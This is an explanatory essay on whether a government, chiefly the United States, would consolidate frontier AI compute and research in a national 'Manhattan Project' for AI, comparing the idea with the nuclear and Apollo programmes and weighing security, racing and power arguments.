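# Would a Government Centralise AI Development in a National Project, and What Would That Take?

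## What a national AI project is and where the idea came from

A national AI project is a programme that a state starts and directs, and that brings most of the country's frontier AI chips and research under one authority. Its advocates often call it a "Manhattan Project" for AI, after the secret American programme that built the atomic bomb during the Second World War. The case for one starts from the belief that AI will become transformative, meaning capable of changing economic and military power as much as the industrial revolution did. A government that believes this has to choose between leaving the technology with the companies that build it and directing their work itself. No government had announced a national project by December 2026. Most of the debate concerns the United States, where the largest developers are based.

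### How a frontier model is made

Companies that train the most capable models ("frontier developers") need data, specialised chips and expert staff. Building a leading system from scratch costs hundreds of millions of dollars, according to the *International AI Safety Report 2026*, written by more than 100 independent experts. Staff first collect and clean large amounts of text, images and sound, much of it from the internet. In the next stage, called pre-training, they feed this data to a neural network, a web of simple calculating units. When the network makes mistakes, an algorithm adjusts the strength of the connections between the units. Pre-training lasts weeks or months and uses tens or hundreds of thousands of chips in data centres. Developers then refine the model in post-training, for example by rewarding good answers and penalising bad ones. This stage takes less computing but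 a lot of human labour.

The connection strengths this process produces are called the model's weights. They are only numbers, so anyone who copies them can run the model without paying to train it. Chips can be reused after a training run, either to train the next model or to answer users' questions. Since the start of 2025, developers have got more of their gains from post-training and from letting models compute for longer before they answer. A state that wanted to lead would therefore need large numbers of chips well after the first training run had ended.

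People in the field call this computing capacity "compute" and measure it in two ways. For a training run, they count the arithmetic operations, or FLOP. The largest runs probably passed 10^26 FLOP in 2025, according to a summary of the Safety Report on the law blog Inside Privacy. For a stock of chips, they count H100-equivalents, the number of Nvidia H100 chips that would have the same capacity. *Our estimates of how much computing power is used* (2026), from the research group Epoch AI, converts other chips by dividing their peak speed by that of the H100, so one of Google's TPUv7 chips counts as about 2.3. Running at 40 per cent of their peak speed, 100,000 H100s would need about a month to perform 10^26 operations.

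### Who holds the parts

At the end of 2025, OpenAI used about 1.7 million H100-equivalents, Google DeepMind 1.6 million, Anthropic 1.2 million, Meta Superintelligence Labs 1 million and SpaceXAI 0.6 million. These are the central estimates in Epoch AI's *Introducing the AI Chip Users explorer* (2026), and some are imprecise. Google DeepMind's figure could be anywhere from 1 million to 2.5 million, because outsiders do not know how Google divides its chips between the lab, its cloud customers and its other products. The totals have also grown since then. OpenAI committed to spending about $50 billion on compute in 2026, roughly triple its 2025 budget.

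OpenAI and Anthropic rent nearly all their chips from cloud companies such as Microsoft, Amazon, Google and Oracle. By Epoch AI's count, those four and Meta owned 71 per cent of the world's AI compute in the last quarter of 2025, up from 63 per cent at the start of 2024. The central estimates for the five frontier labs' usage add up to about 6.1 million H100-equivalents, out of the roughly 16 million that Epoch AI estimates are running worldwide. A government that took over OpenAI or Anthropic would therefore get researchers and model weights but hardly any chips. To gather the compute, it would also have to deal with the cloud companies and the other customers who share their data centres.

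The federal government has no frontier AI developer of its own. It is a customer for private companies' models and, increasingly, a reviewer of the companies' conduct. On 28 February 2025, scientists from nine national laboratories spent a day trying out OpenAI and Anthropic models on research problems (Oak Ridge National Laboratory, *Energy Secretary focuses on American leadership during ORNL visit*). This review became more formal in October 2026, when President Trump announced a "Super Intelligence Force" on AI policy, led by the director of national intelligence and the chairman of the Federal Trade Commission, which regulates competition and consumer protection (Ruberry, *Trump unveils AI task force*, 2026). The force began work that month with a 120-day deadline and told the AI companies to report incidents (Stan, *Super Intelligence Force starts work with a 120-day clock*, 2026).

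The Super Intelligence Force coordinates policy on AI in general and does not build anything. Its name can mislead because AI researchers use "superintelligence" to mean a system much smarter than any human, but an executive order had already told federal agencies to use "Super Intelligence" in place of "artificial intelligence", as Open Magazine noted in *Trump Announces 'Super Intelligence Force' to Coordinate US AI Policy* (2026). How well the force can review the companies depends partly on what they disclose, and the *International AI Safety Report 2026* found that policymakers know little about how developers build and test the most advanced models, especially models kept inside the companies.

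### What counts as a national project

"Manhattan Project for AI" is a loose phrase. Berg and Ho (2025), in *How big could an "AI Manhattan Project" get?*, an analysis for Epoch AI, tied it down to three features:

1. The US government initiates the project.
2. The project consolidates private AI resources such as compute.
3. Total investment in compute reaches a share of gross domestic product (GDP) similar to that of the Manhattan Project, or of the Apollo programme that put people on the Moon, at its peak.

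The third feature means spending somewhere between $100 billion and $250 billion a year. Berg and Ho put the Manhattan Project's peak spending at 0.4 per cent of GDP, or about $122 billion in the 2025 economy, and Apollo's at 0.8 per cent, or about $244 billion. *Beyond a Manhattan Project for Artificial General Intelligence* (Chessen and Martell, 2025) gives about 0.4 per cent for both programmes. The Apollo estimates probably differ because Berg and Ho counted NASA's whole budget in its peak years.

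Of the three, consolidation most distinguishes a national project. Governments initiate many programmes that are not comparable to the Manhattan Project. Companies could also reach the same level of spending without government involvement. Berg and Ho observed that $244 billion a year was in line with the existing trend in Nvidia's AI sales to American companies. But companies do not pool their chips on their own. Assuming a national project pooled them, Berg and Ho estimated that it could carry out a training run of 2 × 10^29 FLOP by the end of 2027, about 10,000 times the size of the run behind OpenAI's GPT-4.

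Consolidation does not require nationalisation, the transfer of a company or its assets to state ownership. A government could leave ownership unchanged and direct how the chips are used by contract or legal order. Berg and Ho deliberately left open how secret a project would be and how much it would rely on private firms.

Subsidies, regulation and military purchasing are more familiar kinds of state action, but they do not meet the definition. A subsidy lowers the cost of what companies already want to do. The U.S. Department of Energy, for example, chose four federal sites, including Oak Ridge in Tennessee and Savannah River in South Carolina, and planned to invite private partners to develop data centres and power plants there. Regulation puts conditions on companies' work, as the order to report incidents does, but lets them decide what to train. In military purchasing, the state buys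 a product, and the seller keeps its model weights and its other customers. Purchasing is the hardest of the three to distinguish from a national project, because a contract that committed most of a developer's chips and let officials decide what those chips train would amount to consolidation.

### From prediction to recommendation

AI researchers in Silicon Valley had talked about a government project for years before the idea reached a wider public in June 2024, according to *America's Superintelligence Project* (2025), a study of how the United States might set one up. The idea spread through *Situational Awareness*, a series of essays by Leopold Aschenbrenner, a former OpenAI researcher. In the chapter *IV. The Project*, he predicted "some form of government AGI project" by 2027 or 2028. AGI, or artificial general intelligence, is AI that matches people in all kinds of mental work.

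In Aschenbrenner's scenario, AI takes a shocking step forward around 2025 or 2026. Scientists, executives and officials slowly agree that AGI is close, and at some point an AI does something frightening, perhaps helping a novice make a biological weapon. By 2026 or 2027, people in Washington are asking whether they need a Manhattan Project for AI. The leading labs then merge more or less voluntarily, Congress appropriates trillions of dollars for chips and power, and a few hundred core researchers move to a secure site.

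Aschenbrenner cited two precedents for such an abrupt turn. One was March 2020, when the United States went from playing down Covid to shutting down within weeks, and Congress appropriated more than 10 per cent of GDP. The other was the atomic bomb. Albert Einstein's warning letter reached President Roosevelt in 1939, but the physicist Enrico Fermi at first received only $6,000 for research, and the full effort began in December 1941. Both cases are good evidence that a slow government can move very fast once it is convinced, but weaker evidence that it would take charge of an existing industry, since no company was building atomic bombs in 1941 and much of the Covid money went out as payments to households and firms.

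Aschenbrenner presented his main claim as a forecast of what will happen, whether or not it is good. In the same chapter he also argued for a project, chiefly on grounds of espionage, safety and democratic control, and called it the only sane option. The forecast is broad, because he thought literal nationalisation possible but expected something softer, such as a joint venture between cloud companies, labs and government, or a relationship like the Pentagon's with Boeing. On a generous reading, a big defence contract would fulfil it, though such a contract might not consolidate AI development at all.

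In *Aschenbrenner's Receipts*, Dubach (2026) checked the predictions against events up to 21 May 2026. Most predictions about technology and infrastructure had come true or were on course. Most of the political ones had not come true. The labs had not merged, Congress had not approved trillions of dollars, and the government had not used the Defense Production Act for any such project. That 1950 law lets the president put defence orders first. Dubach called this verdict provisional because some deadlines run to 2028 or later.

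Five months after Aschenbrenner's essays, a congressional advisory commission backed the idea. The first recommendation in the U.S.-China Economic and Security Review Commission's *2024 Report to Congress*, dated 19 November 2024, was that Congress fund "a Manhattan Project-like program dedicated to racing to and acquiring" AGI. Congress created the commission in 2000 to study the security effects of trade with China, and it can only advise. A Reuters report carried by XM described it as known for hawkish proposals. All 12 members voted for the report, which defined AGI as systems that "would surpass the sharpest human minds at every task".

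The commission proposed that Congress give the executive branch authority and money to sign multiyear contracts with leading AI, cloud and data-centre companies. It also proposed that the secretary of defense give goods the AI industry needs a "DX rating", the highest priority in the system that decides whose orders suppliers must fill first. The recommendation includes no sum and no call for companies to merge or hand over chips or weights. Of Berg and Ho's features, it has a government start and perhaps the spending, but no consolidation. Jacob Helberg, one of the commissioners, told Reuters that a public-private partnership might, for example, make it easier to get permits for data centres, which would be an even milder measure.

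Others soon adapted the comparison. In January 2025 the Special Competitive Studies Project, a Washington think tank, sent the president a memo, *Artificial General Intelligence (AGI)*, calling for several "moonshot" programmes in parallel, including a computing cluster on a military base near Washington under a general. The memo stated that the United States had no explicitly named national AGI programme, and it listed nationalisation as an issue the government still had to clarify. Chessen and Martell answered the commission that April. They accepted the need for a very large programme but wanted it modelled on Apollo, public and civilian-led, because they expected secrecy and centralisation to reduce public trust in AI. Their version would spend heavily on education, energy, safety research and the spread of AI through the economy. It might match Apollo in size without gathering the companies'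 chips in one place.

### The Energy Department's slogan

The phrase suited the Department of Energy, which descends from the Manhattan Project. As Poneman recounted in *Putting the Department of Energy into AI and Vice Versa* (2024), the project became the Atomic Energy Commission, then in 1974 the Energy Research and Development Administration, and three years later part of the new department. Poneman thought some of the surviving institutions could help with AI, but that the analogy between AI and atomic fission "breaks down rather quickly".

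Energy Secretary Chris Wright nonetheless called for a "Manhattan Project 2" when he visited Oak Ridge National Laboratory with OpenAI's co-founder Greg Brockman on the day of the February 2025 trial of AI models. The policy attached to the phrase was modest. The local broadcaster WPLN reported that the department would promote nuclear energy at the site, mainly to power AI. In July Wright wrote that "The AI race is the second Manhattan project", on the day that President Trump announced $92 billion of private investment in data centres and energy, according to The Hill's *Trump Energy secretary*. The department also described the data centres planned for its four sites as a step towards "the next Manhattan Project". That November the White House compared the scale of the Genesis Mission, an Energy Department programme that applies AI to scientific research, to that of the Manhattan Project,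 Tom's Hardware reported.

In each of these cases, officials used the slogan to convey urgency, and the companies kept their chips and models. Its use is therefore poor evidence that a national project is near, though it does show that the comparison has become ordinary in Washington. In *The Manhattan Project Mindset*, a critique of the nuclear analogy, Gibbons (2026) found the comparison throughout government rhetoric, policy debates and the press.

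By 2026 some people were openly calling for state ownership, for reasons that had little to do with a race against China. In *We Need to Nationalize the AI Companies* (2026), the journalist Spencer Ackerman argued that a weapon of mass destruction could not be left to oligarchs. Adam Thierer had made the opposite case that June in *The United States Must Reject Government Control of Artificial Intelligence* (2026), published by the R Street Institute, a free-market think tank. He reasoned that every major technological revolution brings calls for central management and that AI is only the latest example.

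### Would a government do it, and could it?

These writers mostly address one of two questions. The first is whether a government convinced that AI will decide national power would choose a national project over contracts, subsidies or regulation. Aschenbrenner's forecast is about this choice, and the chapter concedes that "scarcely any attention" had gone into how a project would be organised. The second question is whether a government that had chosen a project could carry it out, given the law, the supply of chips and electricity, and researchers who are free to resign. Berg and Ho addressed part of this second question. They assumed ample money and political support, asked whether there would be enough chips and electricity, and said they were not predicting a project. *America's Superintelligence Project*, based on a year of work, also mainly addresses the second question and warns that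 setting up and securing a project would not be easy.

Whether a government would want a national AI project and whether it could run one are separate questions. One government might have every legal power it needed and still find contracts cheaper, while another might want a project badly but be unable to keep the staff. If 2028 ends without a project, Aschenbrenner will have been wrong about the date, but we will not be able to tell from that alone whether Washington was unwilling or unable.

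## What the nuclear and space programmes required

The Manhattan Project and Apollo are the usual models for a national AI project because both reached a very difficult goal within a few years. In each, one government agency was in charge, private contractors did most of the work, and the government wanted the product for itself. The two projects differed in how secret they were and in how many technical approaches they tried at once. Neither had to absorb companies that were already making what the government wanted.

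### How the Manhattan Project worked

American research on an atomic bomb started in university laboratories, under a civilian office headed by the engineer Vannevar Bush. In 1942 Roosevelt gave the task to the Army Corps of Engineers, which had experience managing huge building contracts. The corps set up the Manhattan Engineer District, which General Leslie Groves ran from September 1942. Groves chose the sites and contractors, controlled security and reported to a small committee of senior officials and officers. J. Robert Oppenheimer, who directed the bomb laboratory at Los Alamos in New Mexico, worked under him. *The U.S. Army and a Second Manhattan Project for AI*, from the Washington think tank CSIS, stresses that the Army enabled the project by building and guarding the secret towns where the scientists worked.

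The hardest part was getting the explosive material. A bomb needs either plutonium, which comes from nuclear reactors, or uranium-235, which makes up less than 1 per cent of natural uranium. Uranium-235 behaves almost exactly like the common form, uranium-238, so engineers had to separate the two by their tiny difference in weight. Nobody knew which method would work on a large scale. In a passage of his memoir quoted in Isegoria's *The demands for copper to be used in defense projects far exceeded* (2025), Groves recalled cutting the candidates to two "for practical reasons". He later added a third, and paid for plutonium as well:

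- At the Y-12 plant in Oak Ridge, Tennessee, magnets bent beams of electrically charged uranium. The lighter atoms followed a tighter curve and landed in a separate collector.
- At K-25, also in Oak Ridge, pumps forced a uranium gas through a long series of porous barriers. The lighter molecules got through slightly faster.
- At S-50, a smaller Oak Ridge plant added in 1944, a liquid uranium compound flowed between a hot wall and a cold one. The lighter molecules gathered near the hot wall.
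- At Hanford, in Washington state, reactors turned uranium-238 into plutonium.

This insurance was expensive, with K-25 and Y-12 together accounting for more than half of all the money spent up to the end of 1945. It proved useful in an unexpected way. No single uranium plant could do all the enrichment in time, so in 1945 engineers ran the three plants in series, each further enriching the output of the one before.

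Companies built and operated the plants under Army contracts. The chemical firm DuPont did so at Hanford for its costs plus a fee of one dollar. Tennessee Eastman, a subsidiary of Kodak, operated Y-12, and Union Carbide operated K-25. The University of California managed Los Alamos. The contractors also contributed their own judgement. DuPont gave the first large Hanford reactor about 500 more fuel channels than the physicists had asked for. When an unforeseen by-product shut down the chain reaction in September 1944, operators overcame the problem by loading extra uranium into the spare channels.

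Groves also obtained the right to use the highest wartime priority rating for urgent orders. The rating put the project at the front of the queue, but it could not overcome absolute shortages. Defence orders for copper, for example, far exceeded the national supply, so the Treasury lent the project more than 14,000 tons of silver to wind the magnets at Y-12. Electricity was less of a strain. Records cited by the nuclear historian Alex Wellerstein suggest that Oak Ridge used about 0.9 per cent of American electricity, and he thinks the popular figure of a seventh is much too high.

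The Manhattan Project had spent $1.89 billion by the end of 1945, of which 63 per cent went to Oak Ridge, 21 per cent to Hanford and 4 per cent to Los Alamos, according to *The price of the Manhattan Project* (Wellerstein, 2013). Nearly three-quarters of the total was spent on plant rather than operations. Wellerstein concluded that the bomb was more a feat of industrial production than of research, and that Germany failed mainly because it never moved from laboratory research to industrial production. The comparison with AI is fairly good, since a frontier developer also needs a vast and costly plant. One difference is that private companies already owned the AI plant in 2026, while the plant for the bomb had yet to be built in 1942.

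The Manhattan Project's workforce grew from almost nothing in late 1942 to 125,310 people in June 1944. At most a couple of thousand of them worked at Los Alamos and its related sites. Workers kept leaving, so the total number who worked on the project was much higher. Wellerstein (2013), in *How many people worked on the Manhattan Project?*, estimated it at about 485,000 by August 1945. Construction crews at Hanford turned over at 20 per cent a month, and three workers resigned for every one dismissed. Those who left often cited bad working conditions or illness, and almost never wages. Groves could tolerate this turnover among builders because he could replace them, but a national AI project could not replace a few hundred leading researchers.

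The Manhattan Project's early planners badly underestimated its cost. Deborah Stine's *The Manhattan Project, the Apollo Program, and Federal Energy Technology R&D Programs* (Congressional Research Service, 2009) gives the original estimate as about $148 million for 1942 to 1944. Actual spending in those years was $1.3 billion, almost nine times as much. The secretary of war discouraged members of Congress from asking questions, and in February 1944 congressional leaders gave the War Department effectively unlimited funding while knowing almost nothing about the project. The sums were easier to hide amid the spending of a world war. Brookings' *The Costs of the Manhattan Project* puts spending up to August 1945 at $20 billion in 1996 dollars, less than a third of what the United States spent on tanks.

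### The state monopoly of 1946

When the war ended, Congress had to decide who would own this new industry. While it argued, the organisation that Groves had built began to decay, and more than 10,000 workers left in September 1945 alone. The Atomic Energy Act of 1946 gave the industry to a civilian Atomic Energy Commission, which took over from the Army on 1 January 1947. The president appointed its five commissioners, the Senate confirmed them, and a joint committee of Congress oversaw their work.

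The act gave the government a monopoly on owning fissile material and, apart from small research facilities, the plants that made it. It barred private patents on atomic weapons. It also restricted information about weapons and fissile material as soon as the information existed, even if the person who produced it had never worked for the state. Contractors nevertheless continued to run the sites, with General Electric replacing DuPont at Hanford. Congress loosened the monopoly in 1954 by letting companies own reactors under licence, and in 1964 it let them own the fuel.

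This is the closest American precedent for a state keeping a whole technology to itself, and it shows that public ownership and private operation can coexist for decades. It was also unusually cheap to set up, because Washington had paid for almost everything in the industry and there were hardly any private owners to buy out. According to an article in the South China Morning Post, the wartime government took the land, hired the scientists, set the agenda and controlled the patents. By Wellerstein's count, the project's patent officers catalogued 5,600 inventions, covering everything from uranium ore to the finished bomb. An equivalent law for AI would have to deal with chips, models and patents that already have private owners.

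### How Apollo worked

Apollo shows that a programme of this size can succeed in the open. Congress created NASA, a civilian agency, in 1958 in response to the Soviet satellite Sputnik. In May 1961, weeks after the Soviet Union put the first man into space, President Kennedy asked Congress to commit to landing a man on the Moon and bringing him back by the end of the decade. The programme's official goals also included scientific exploration and American pre-eminence in space, but meeting Kennedy's goal on time was widely understood to be the test of its success.

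NASA settled on one route, whereas Groves had paid for several. In 1962 it chose to send a spacecraft to lunar orbit on a single rocket and detach a small lander there, rejecting plans to land a much larger craft or to assemble one in Earth orbit. It divided the hardware among contractors. Boeing, North American Aviation and Douglas each built a stage of the Saturn V rocket, North American also built the main spacecraft, and Grumman built the lander. Contractors received between 80 and 90 per cent of NASA's budget in the 1960s and, by NASA's count, employed 376,700 people in 1965, about eleven for every civil servant. The civil servants still had to know enough to check the contractors' work. After a fire on the launch pad killed three astronauts in January 1967, NASA found serious faults in the spacecraft and in its own supervision, and redesigned the cabin before flying a crew again.

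Spending peaked in the 1966 financial year, three years before the first landing. Apollo received $3.0 billion of NASA's $4.5 billion that year, so using the whole agency's budget for comparison overstates the Moon programme's cost by half. The total for Apollo also depends on what one includes. The Congressional Research Service used a NASA figure of $19.4 billion and noted another, unexplained figure of $25.4 billion. The Saturn V was the largest item, at $6.4 billion. NASA cancelled the last three planned landings in 1970, and the final crew left the Moon in December 1972.

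| | Manhattan Project | Apollo |
|---|---|---|
| Years | 1942–1946 | 1960–1973 (financial years) |
| Total cost at the time | $2.2 billion | $19.4 billion |
| Total cost in 2008 dollars | $22 billion | $98 billion |
| Peak share of GDP | 0.4 per cent | 0.4 per cent |
| Peak workforce | 125,310 (June 1944) | about 411,000 (1965, all of NASA's programmes) |
| Share spent through contractors | Most; no exact figure, but government overhead took only 2 per cent | 80–90 per cent (all of NASA) |

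The Congressional Research Service placed the Manhattan Project's peak spending in 1946. That is probably an error, since the monthly figures in the Atomic Energy Commission's official history show that spending peaked in 1944, at $939 million for the year.

Spending on both programmes rose and fell quickly. Monthly spending on the Manhattan Project dropped from $59 million in October 1945 to $24 million in November. This pattern suits a task that ends, such as a Moon landing, better than it suits AI, because a state that wanted to stay ahead would have to keep training new models.

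### Programmes that started late or missed their goal

People remember these two projects because they worked, so judging state projects by them alone gives too favourable a view. The Soviet atomic bomb project also succeeded, but under a very different system. After Hiroshima, Stalin put the secret police chief, Lavrentiy Beria, in charge of a special committee that could claim almost any labour or material. Prisoners did much of the construction. Wellerstein cites estimates that about 600,000 people worked on the project in all, a share of the population close to that of the American project. The Soviet Union tested its first bomb in August 1949, four years after the committee was formed.

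Soviet scientists knew that a bomb was possible and had detailed designs from spies at Los Alamos, but they still needed four years, mostly because they had to find uranium and build reactors and processing plants. Central direction worked in a dictatorship as well as a democracy, at least for a rival that was copying a proven design. Groves had thought that the Soviet Union might need as long as 20 years, and its faster success is evidence against expecting a national project to give its owner a lasting monopoly.

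With its Fifth Generation project, Japan tried to lead in AI itself. In 1982 the Ministry of International Trade and Industry set out to build computers that would reason by applying rules of logic, with many processors working at once. It hoped people would be able to talk to them in ordinary language. The country's main electronics firms lent researchers to a new institute in Tokyo, and the government spent about $400 million over ten years. The institute built working parallel computers, but few customers bought them. Ordinary microprocessors had improved so fast that cheap standard machines could do much of the same work. Later progress in AI came mostly from neural networks that learn from data, an approach the planners had not chosen.

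The United States replied with the Strategic Computing Initiative. From 1983 the Pentagon's research agency, DARPA, spent about $1 billion over a decade on chips, computer designs and AI software. It aimed to combine these in three military products: a driverless vehicle, an electronic assistant for fighter pilots and a system to help naval commanders manage a battle. The parts advanced at different speeds and never combined into the machine intelligence that DARPA had advertised. By the end of the 1980s the agency had moved much of its attention to fast computing in general. The initiative's useful results included parallel computers and a planning program that the military used to move supplies in the Gulf War.

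Both computing programmes show the risk of betting on a technical approach before anyone knows whether it can deliver what officials have promised. They are much weaker evidence about what a very large project could do. Strategic Computing spent roughly $100 million a year, or about 0.002 per cent of American GDP, a share some 200 times smaller than the Manhattan Project's at its peak. Neither programme took over its country's computer industry.

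American energy research is a better test of whether money is enough. The Congressional Research Service counted $118 billion of federal spending on energy technology between 1974 and 2008, in 2008 dollars, almost as much as the $120 billion that the Manhattan Project and Apollo cost together. The energy spending led to no single moment of success, and was spread over 35 years and several goals that sometimes conflicted, such as cheap fuel and a cleaner environment. One part of the effort, the Synthetic Fuels Corporation, supported large plants that industry thought too risky. It closed in 1986 after oil prices fell and the Reagan administration withdrew its support.

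### Who held the technology at the start

In 1942 no company was selling atomic bombs or planning to. The government created the demand, the plants and most of the jobs. When Apollo began, private firms had more relevant experience because they already made aircraft and missiles, but none had its own Moon programme. AI is different because companies were already selling leading models before any government project began.

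The historian Adam Tooze centred an October 2026 *Financial Times* column on the argument that AI differs from the bomb in its political economy. *Against historic normalization* (Tooze, 2026) quotes and extends this argument. Today's dangerous technologies, he writes, are "fuelled by trillionaire greed, junk bonds and jerry-rigged financial engineering". The full column, which Al Bayan published in Arabic as *الذكاء الاصطناعي ليس «مشروع مانهاتن» الجديد* (2026), traces AI to the commercial logic of search engines and advertising. Cash-rich technology companies paid for it at first, and Wall Street became involved as costs rose. Tooze grants that private contractors also profited from the nuclear arms race, but he regards the Manhattan Project itself as a model of state industrial policy.

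He also passes on a colleague's remark that winding down the Manhattan Project would not have crashed the stock market. Groves had no shareholders to compensate and no lenders counting on future sales. A state that took control of AI companies' chips would have to deal with both, which would make a project more expensive and politically harder, but not impossible.

Aschenbrenner's *Situational Awareness* argues that the state has often built weapons through established companies. It cites Boeing, which worked with the military during the Second World War to make the B-29 bomber, at a higher cost than the atomic bomb, and later used what it had learned from bombers to build the 707 airliner. The example supports a large defence contract better than it supports consolidation, because the government did not merge Boeing with its rivals.

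Others doubt that the old methods would transfer. Sebastien Laye, an economist and AI entrepreneur, described a forecasting workshop on the subject in the Washington Examiner's *We need an Operation Warp Speed for AI* (2025). The six forecasters and five policy experts saw benefits in government leadership, especially for security, but were sceptical that officials could manage AI development directly when companies held the lead and the talent. A separate objection, raised in The National Interest (2025), is that the bomb came out of decades of scientific work, not three years of effort. AI also has decades of research behind it, so the objection does not rule out a fast project, but a government would depend on knowledge it had not built up itself.

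### Whether there is a goal to reach

Success in the nuclear and space programmes was easy to judge, because anyone could tell whether a bomb had exploded or astronauts had come home. The Congressional Research Service saw this clarity as a main reason why the two programmes are poor models for energy policy. AGI has no comparably clear test of success. The congressional commission's definition covers every task, so it would be very hard to check whether a system met it. Laye noted that some industry leaders avoid the term AGI and speak of "powerful AI" instead.

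A government could choose a narrower target. The workshop that Laye described used a system that would do ten years' worth of AI research in one year as its target. That is closer to being testable, though people would still argue about how to measure a normal year of progress. It might also be the wrong target. Japan's planners had a fairly specific machine in mind, but being specific didn't help them once the field had moved elsewhere.

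### Who wants the product

The government was the only customer for the atomic bomb and the Moon landing. Researchers quoted in Live Science's *Can Energy Innovation Learn From the Manhattan and Apollo Projects?* pointed out that neither programme needed individuals and firms to adopt its technology. AI companies, by contrast, earn money from the public and from other businesses. An article in Lawfare, a publication on law and national security, argues that AGI will be a general-purpose technology and not a "wonder weapon", so a country will gain most by applying it well across its economy. On this view, a country whose national project restricted access to the best models could miss much of their benefit, even if it built them first.

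Aschenbrenner replies that nuclear technology also had civilian uses, which flourished once the state had dealt with the military emergency. History partly supports him. Private nuclear power did follow, but only after Congress changed the law in 1954. That industry also started from nothing, but a national AI project would have to interrupt or work around services that customers already pay for.

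*An AI Manhattan Project is Not Inevitable*, a reply to Aschenbrenner, depends on the same point. If AGI were like the bomb, a single machine that could carry out any order, governments would fight to keep it to themselves. If it is more like electricity, "intelligence on tap" that goes into thousands of products, a state can protect its military uses without controlling the whole industry. Much of the disagreement is about which description will prove right.

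Rebecca Gibbons accepts the nuclear comparison as a warning about giving one person enormous responsibility for how a technology is used. An American president can order a nuclear launch alone, and the head of an AI company can make a similarly consequential decision to release a model. But the owner of a missile orders the harm it does, whereas a released model does harm through strangers who misuse it. Gibbons wants the analogy's limits understood so that the government has time to deal with these threats. Her argument offers support for a national project, since officials could stop a dangerous release, but also a reason for caution, since putting every leading model under one president would not spread the responsibility more widely.

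The law scholar Roberto Tallarita (2026) defends a different part of the comparison, the builders' motives. In *Why would anyone build it?*, he asked why physicists built a weapon that they knew could wipe out humanity, and found their reasons eerily close to those that AI developers give now. He concluded that superintelligence will very probably be built if it is feasible. He may be right about motives, but that leaves open whether a government or a company would build it.

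### What a state could monopolise

Fissile material gave the United States its lead. Stolen bomb designs saved the Soviet Union time, but it still had to build the factories to produce the material. In 1944 the United States also joined Britain in trying to control the raw material by buying up the world's uranium. This failed to stop the Soviet Union because its prospectors found ore in Central Asia and Eastern Europe.

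Advanced chips are the nearest equivalent in AI. They are expensive, few companies can make them, and large data centres are hard to hide. But if a state began a project in 2026, millions of these chips would already be in use. Even if it had taken all the chips that the five frontier labs used at the end of 2025, others would still have held about three-fifths of the world's AI compute, with much of it held by American cloud companies.

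Model weights are even harder to monopolise than nuclear secrets, because a thief who copied them would have the finished product and need only enough chips to run it. A rival with a working data centre might be able to use stolen weights within days, whereas the Soviet Union needed four years to turn stolen knowledge into a weapon.

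## Deciding whether to centralise

A government that expects AI to determine national power could leave development to companies, regulate them, centralise their work in a national project, threaten to disrupt rivals' projects, or negotiate a ban or treaty. It could also combine some of these, for example by regulating companies at home and deterring rivals abroad. The right choice depends mainly on how suddenly AI will improve, how well anyone can control it and how rivals will respond.

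### What each choice assumes

Leaving development to companies makes sense if AI will improve gradually and countries will gain power mostly by using it widely. RAND's *Running the Right Artificial Intelligence Race* contrasts the popular picture of a sprint to AGI with a "diffusion marathon", in which countries compete to spread AI through their economies. A government that takes this view must also believe that companies can protect their models well enough, or that a thief would gain little from them.

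Regulation suits a government that accepts private development but thinks competition makes companies careless. The government must also believe that officials can recognise dangerous behaviour and write rules in time. A country that adopts such rules need not lose its lead. Jackson (2026), in *Winning the AI Pentathlon Requires Endurance*, counts a nation's gains from AI after subtracting the losses from accidents, misuse and disruption, so a careful country could gain more than a faster one.

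Centralising depends on more beliefs than any other option. The government must believe that a lead in AI would be decisive, that pooling the country's resources would lengthen that lead, that rivals would be unable or unwilling to stop the project, and that the state could control both the AI and the people in charge of it. Barnett and Scher (2025), in *AI Governance to Avoid Extinction*, add that the project would have to convert its lead in AI into power over other countries, which might be difficult even with the best model.

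A government that prefers deterrence must believe that it can track a rival's progress and damage the rival's project without starting a war. One that prefers a ban or treaty must believe that superintelligence would endanger even the country that built it, and that inspectors could catch cheats. The belief that AI will be militarily decisive could therefore lead a government to deterrence or a treaty instead of centralisation.

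### Aschenbrenner's case for centralising

Aschenbrenner's case in *Situational Awareness* starts from military power. He expects superintelligence to make the entire American arsenal obsolete by the early 2030s, and thinks a lead of months could decide a war. *The Manhattan Trap* (Katzke and Futerman, 2024) sets out two conditions for such a decisive lead. AI would have to improve in a very rapid leap, because rivals could match gradual progress or interfere with it in time. It would also have to defeat nuclear deterrence, a nuclear power's ability to answer an attack with a devastating one of its own. The second condition is demanding, because states can cut their nuclear command systems off from outside networks, and even a mostly successful attempt to disable an arsenal could leave dozens of warheads ready to launch (Delaney, *Crucial considerations in ASI deterrence*).

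LawAI, a think tank on law and AI, argues that the winner of the AI race will not rule the world if nuclear deterrence stays intact. If AI threatens deterrence, LawAI expects countries to take great risks to preserve it, whoever is ahead. A government might still want a military advantage short of dominance, but armed forces routinely seek such advantages through ordinary defence contracts, so this goal does not by itself justify taking charge of an industry.

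The risk of theft is a stronger argument for centralising. Aschenbrenner thinks a private company probably cannot withstand the full force of Chinese espionage. Proper security would mean extreme vetting and constant monitoring of researchers, less freedom for them to leave, and physical protection for data centres. He argues that without it, a lead is worthless because China could copy the weights.

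Forethought's *Should There Be Just One Western AGI Project?* (2024) agrees that a single project would have fewer security systems to defend and more resources for defending them. But it would be a more tempting target, so attacks might be heavier and start earlier. If it grew large enough, it could even be harder to protect than several small projects, since it would have more people and buildings. Forethought suspects that centralising would do more to keep model weights from weaker thieves than from China, which has the means to steal them and would have an even stronger motive. The government could also set strict security standards for several companies, or provide the security itself. The risk of theft is therefore a good reason to involve the intelligence agencies, but a much weaker one to merge the labs.

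Aschenbrenner objects to letting AI labs' chief executives command the most powerful military weapon, because he thinks they could use it to overthrow the government. He argues that courts, the constitution and soldiers' refusal of illegal orders have restrained the American state for centuries, whereas the labs' governance arrangements collapsed the first time they were tested. Katzke and Futerman reply that the few officials who controlled the weapon would have the same overwhelming advantage over their fellow citizens. Public command over military AI also does not require public control of all AI development. Aschenbrenner himself notes that Boeing can sell stealth fighters only to the government but sells civilian jets freely. The comparison is imperfect because a stealth fighter is a separate product, while one general model might both write software and help design weapons.

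His remaining reason is that competing domestic companies may neglect safety. A country with a lead could use part of it to improve safety, for instance by delaying a training run for three months while researchers investigated a warning sign. Separate companies would all have to agree to wait, and some might not.

### A model of the race

*Racing to the Precipice* (Armstrong, Bostrom and Shulman, 2013) models this worry about racing mathematically. In the model, *n* teams compete to build the first powerful AI. Each has a capability *c*, a random number between 0 and a maximum *µ*, and chooses a safety level *s* between 0 (no precautions) and 1 (complete safety). Precautions slow a team down, so its score is *c* − *s*, and the team with the highest score wins. The winner's AI works as intended with probability *s* and otherwise causes a disaster.

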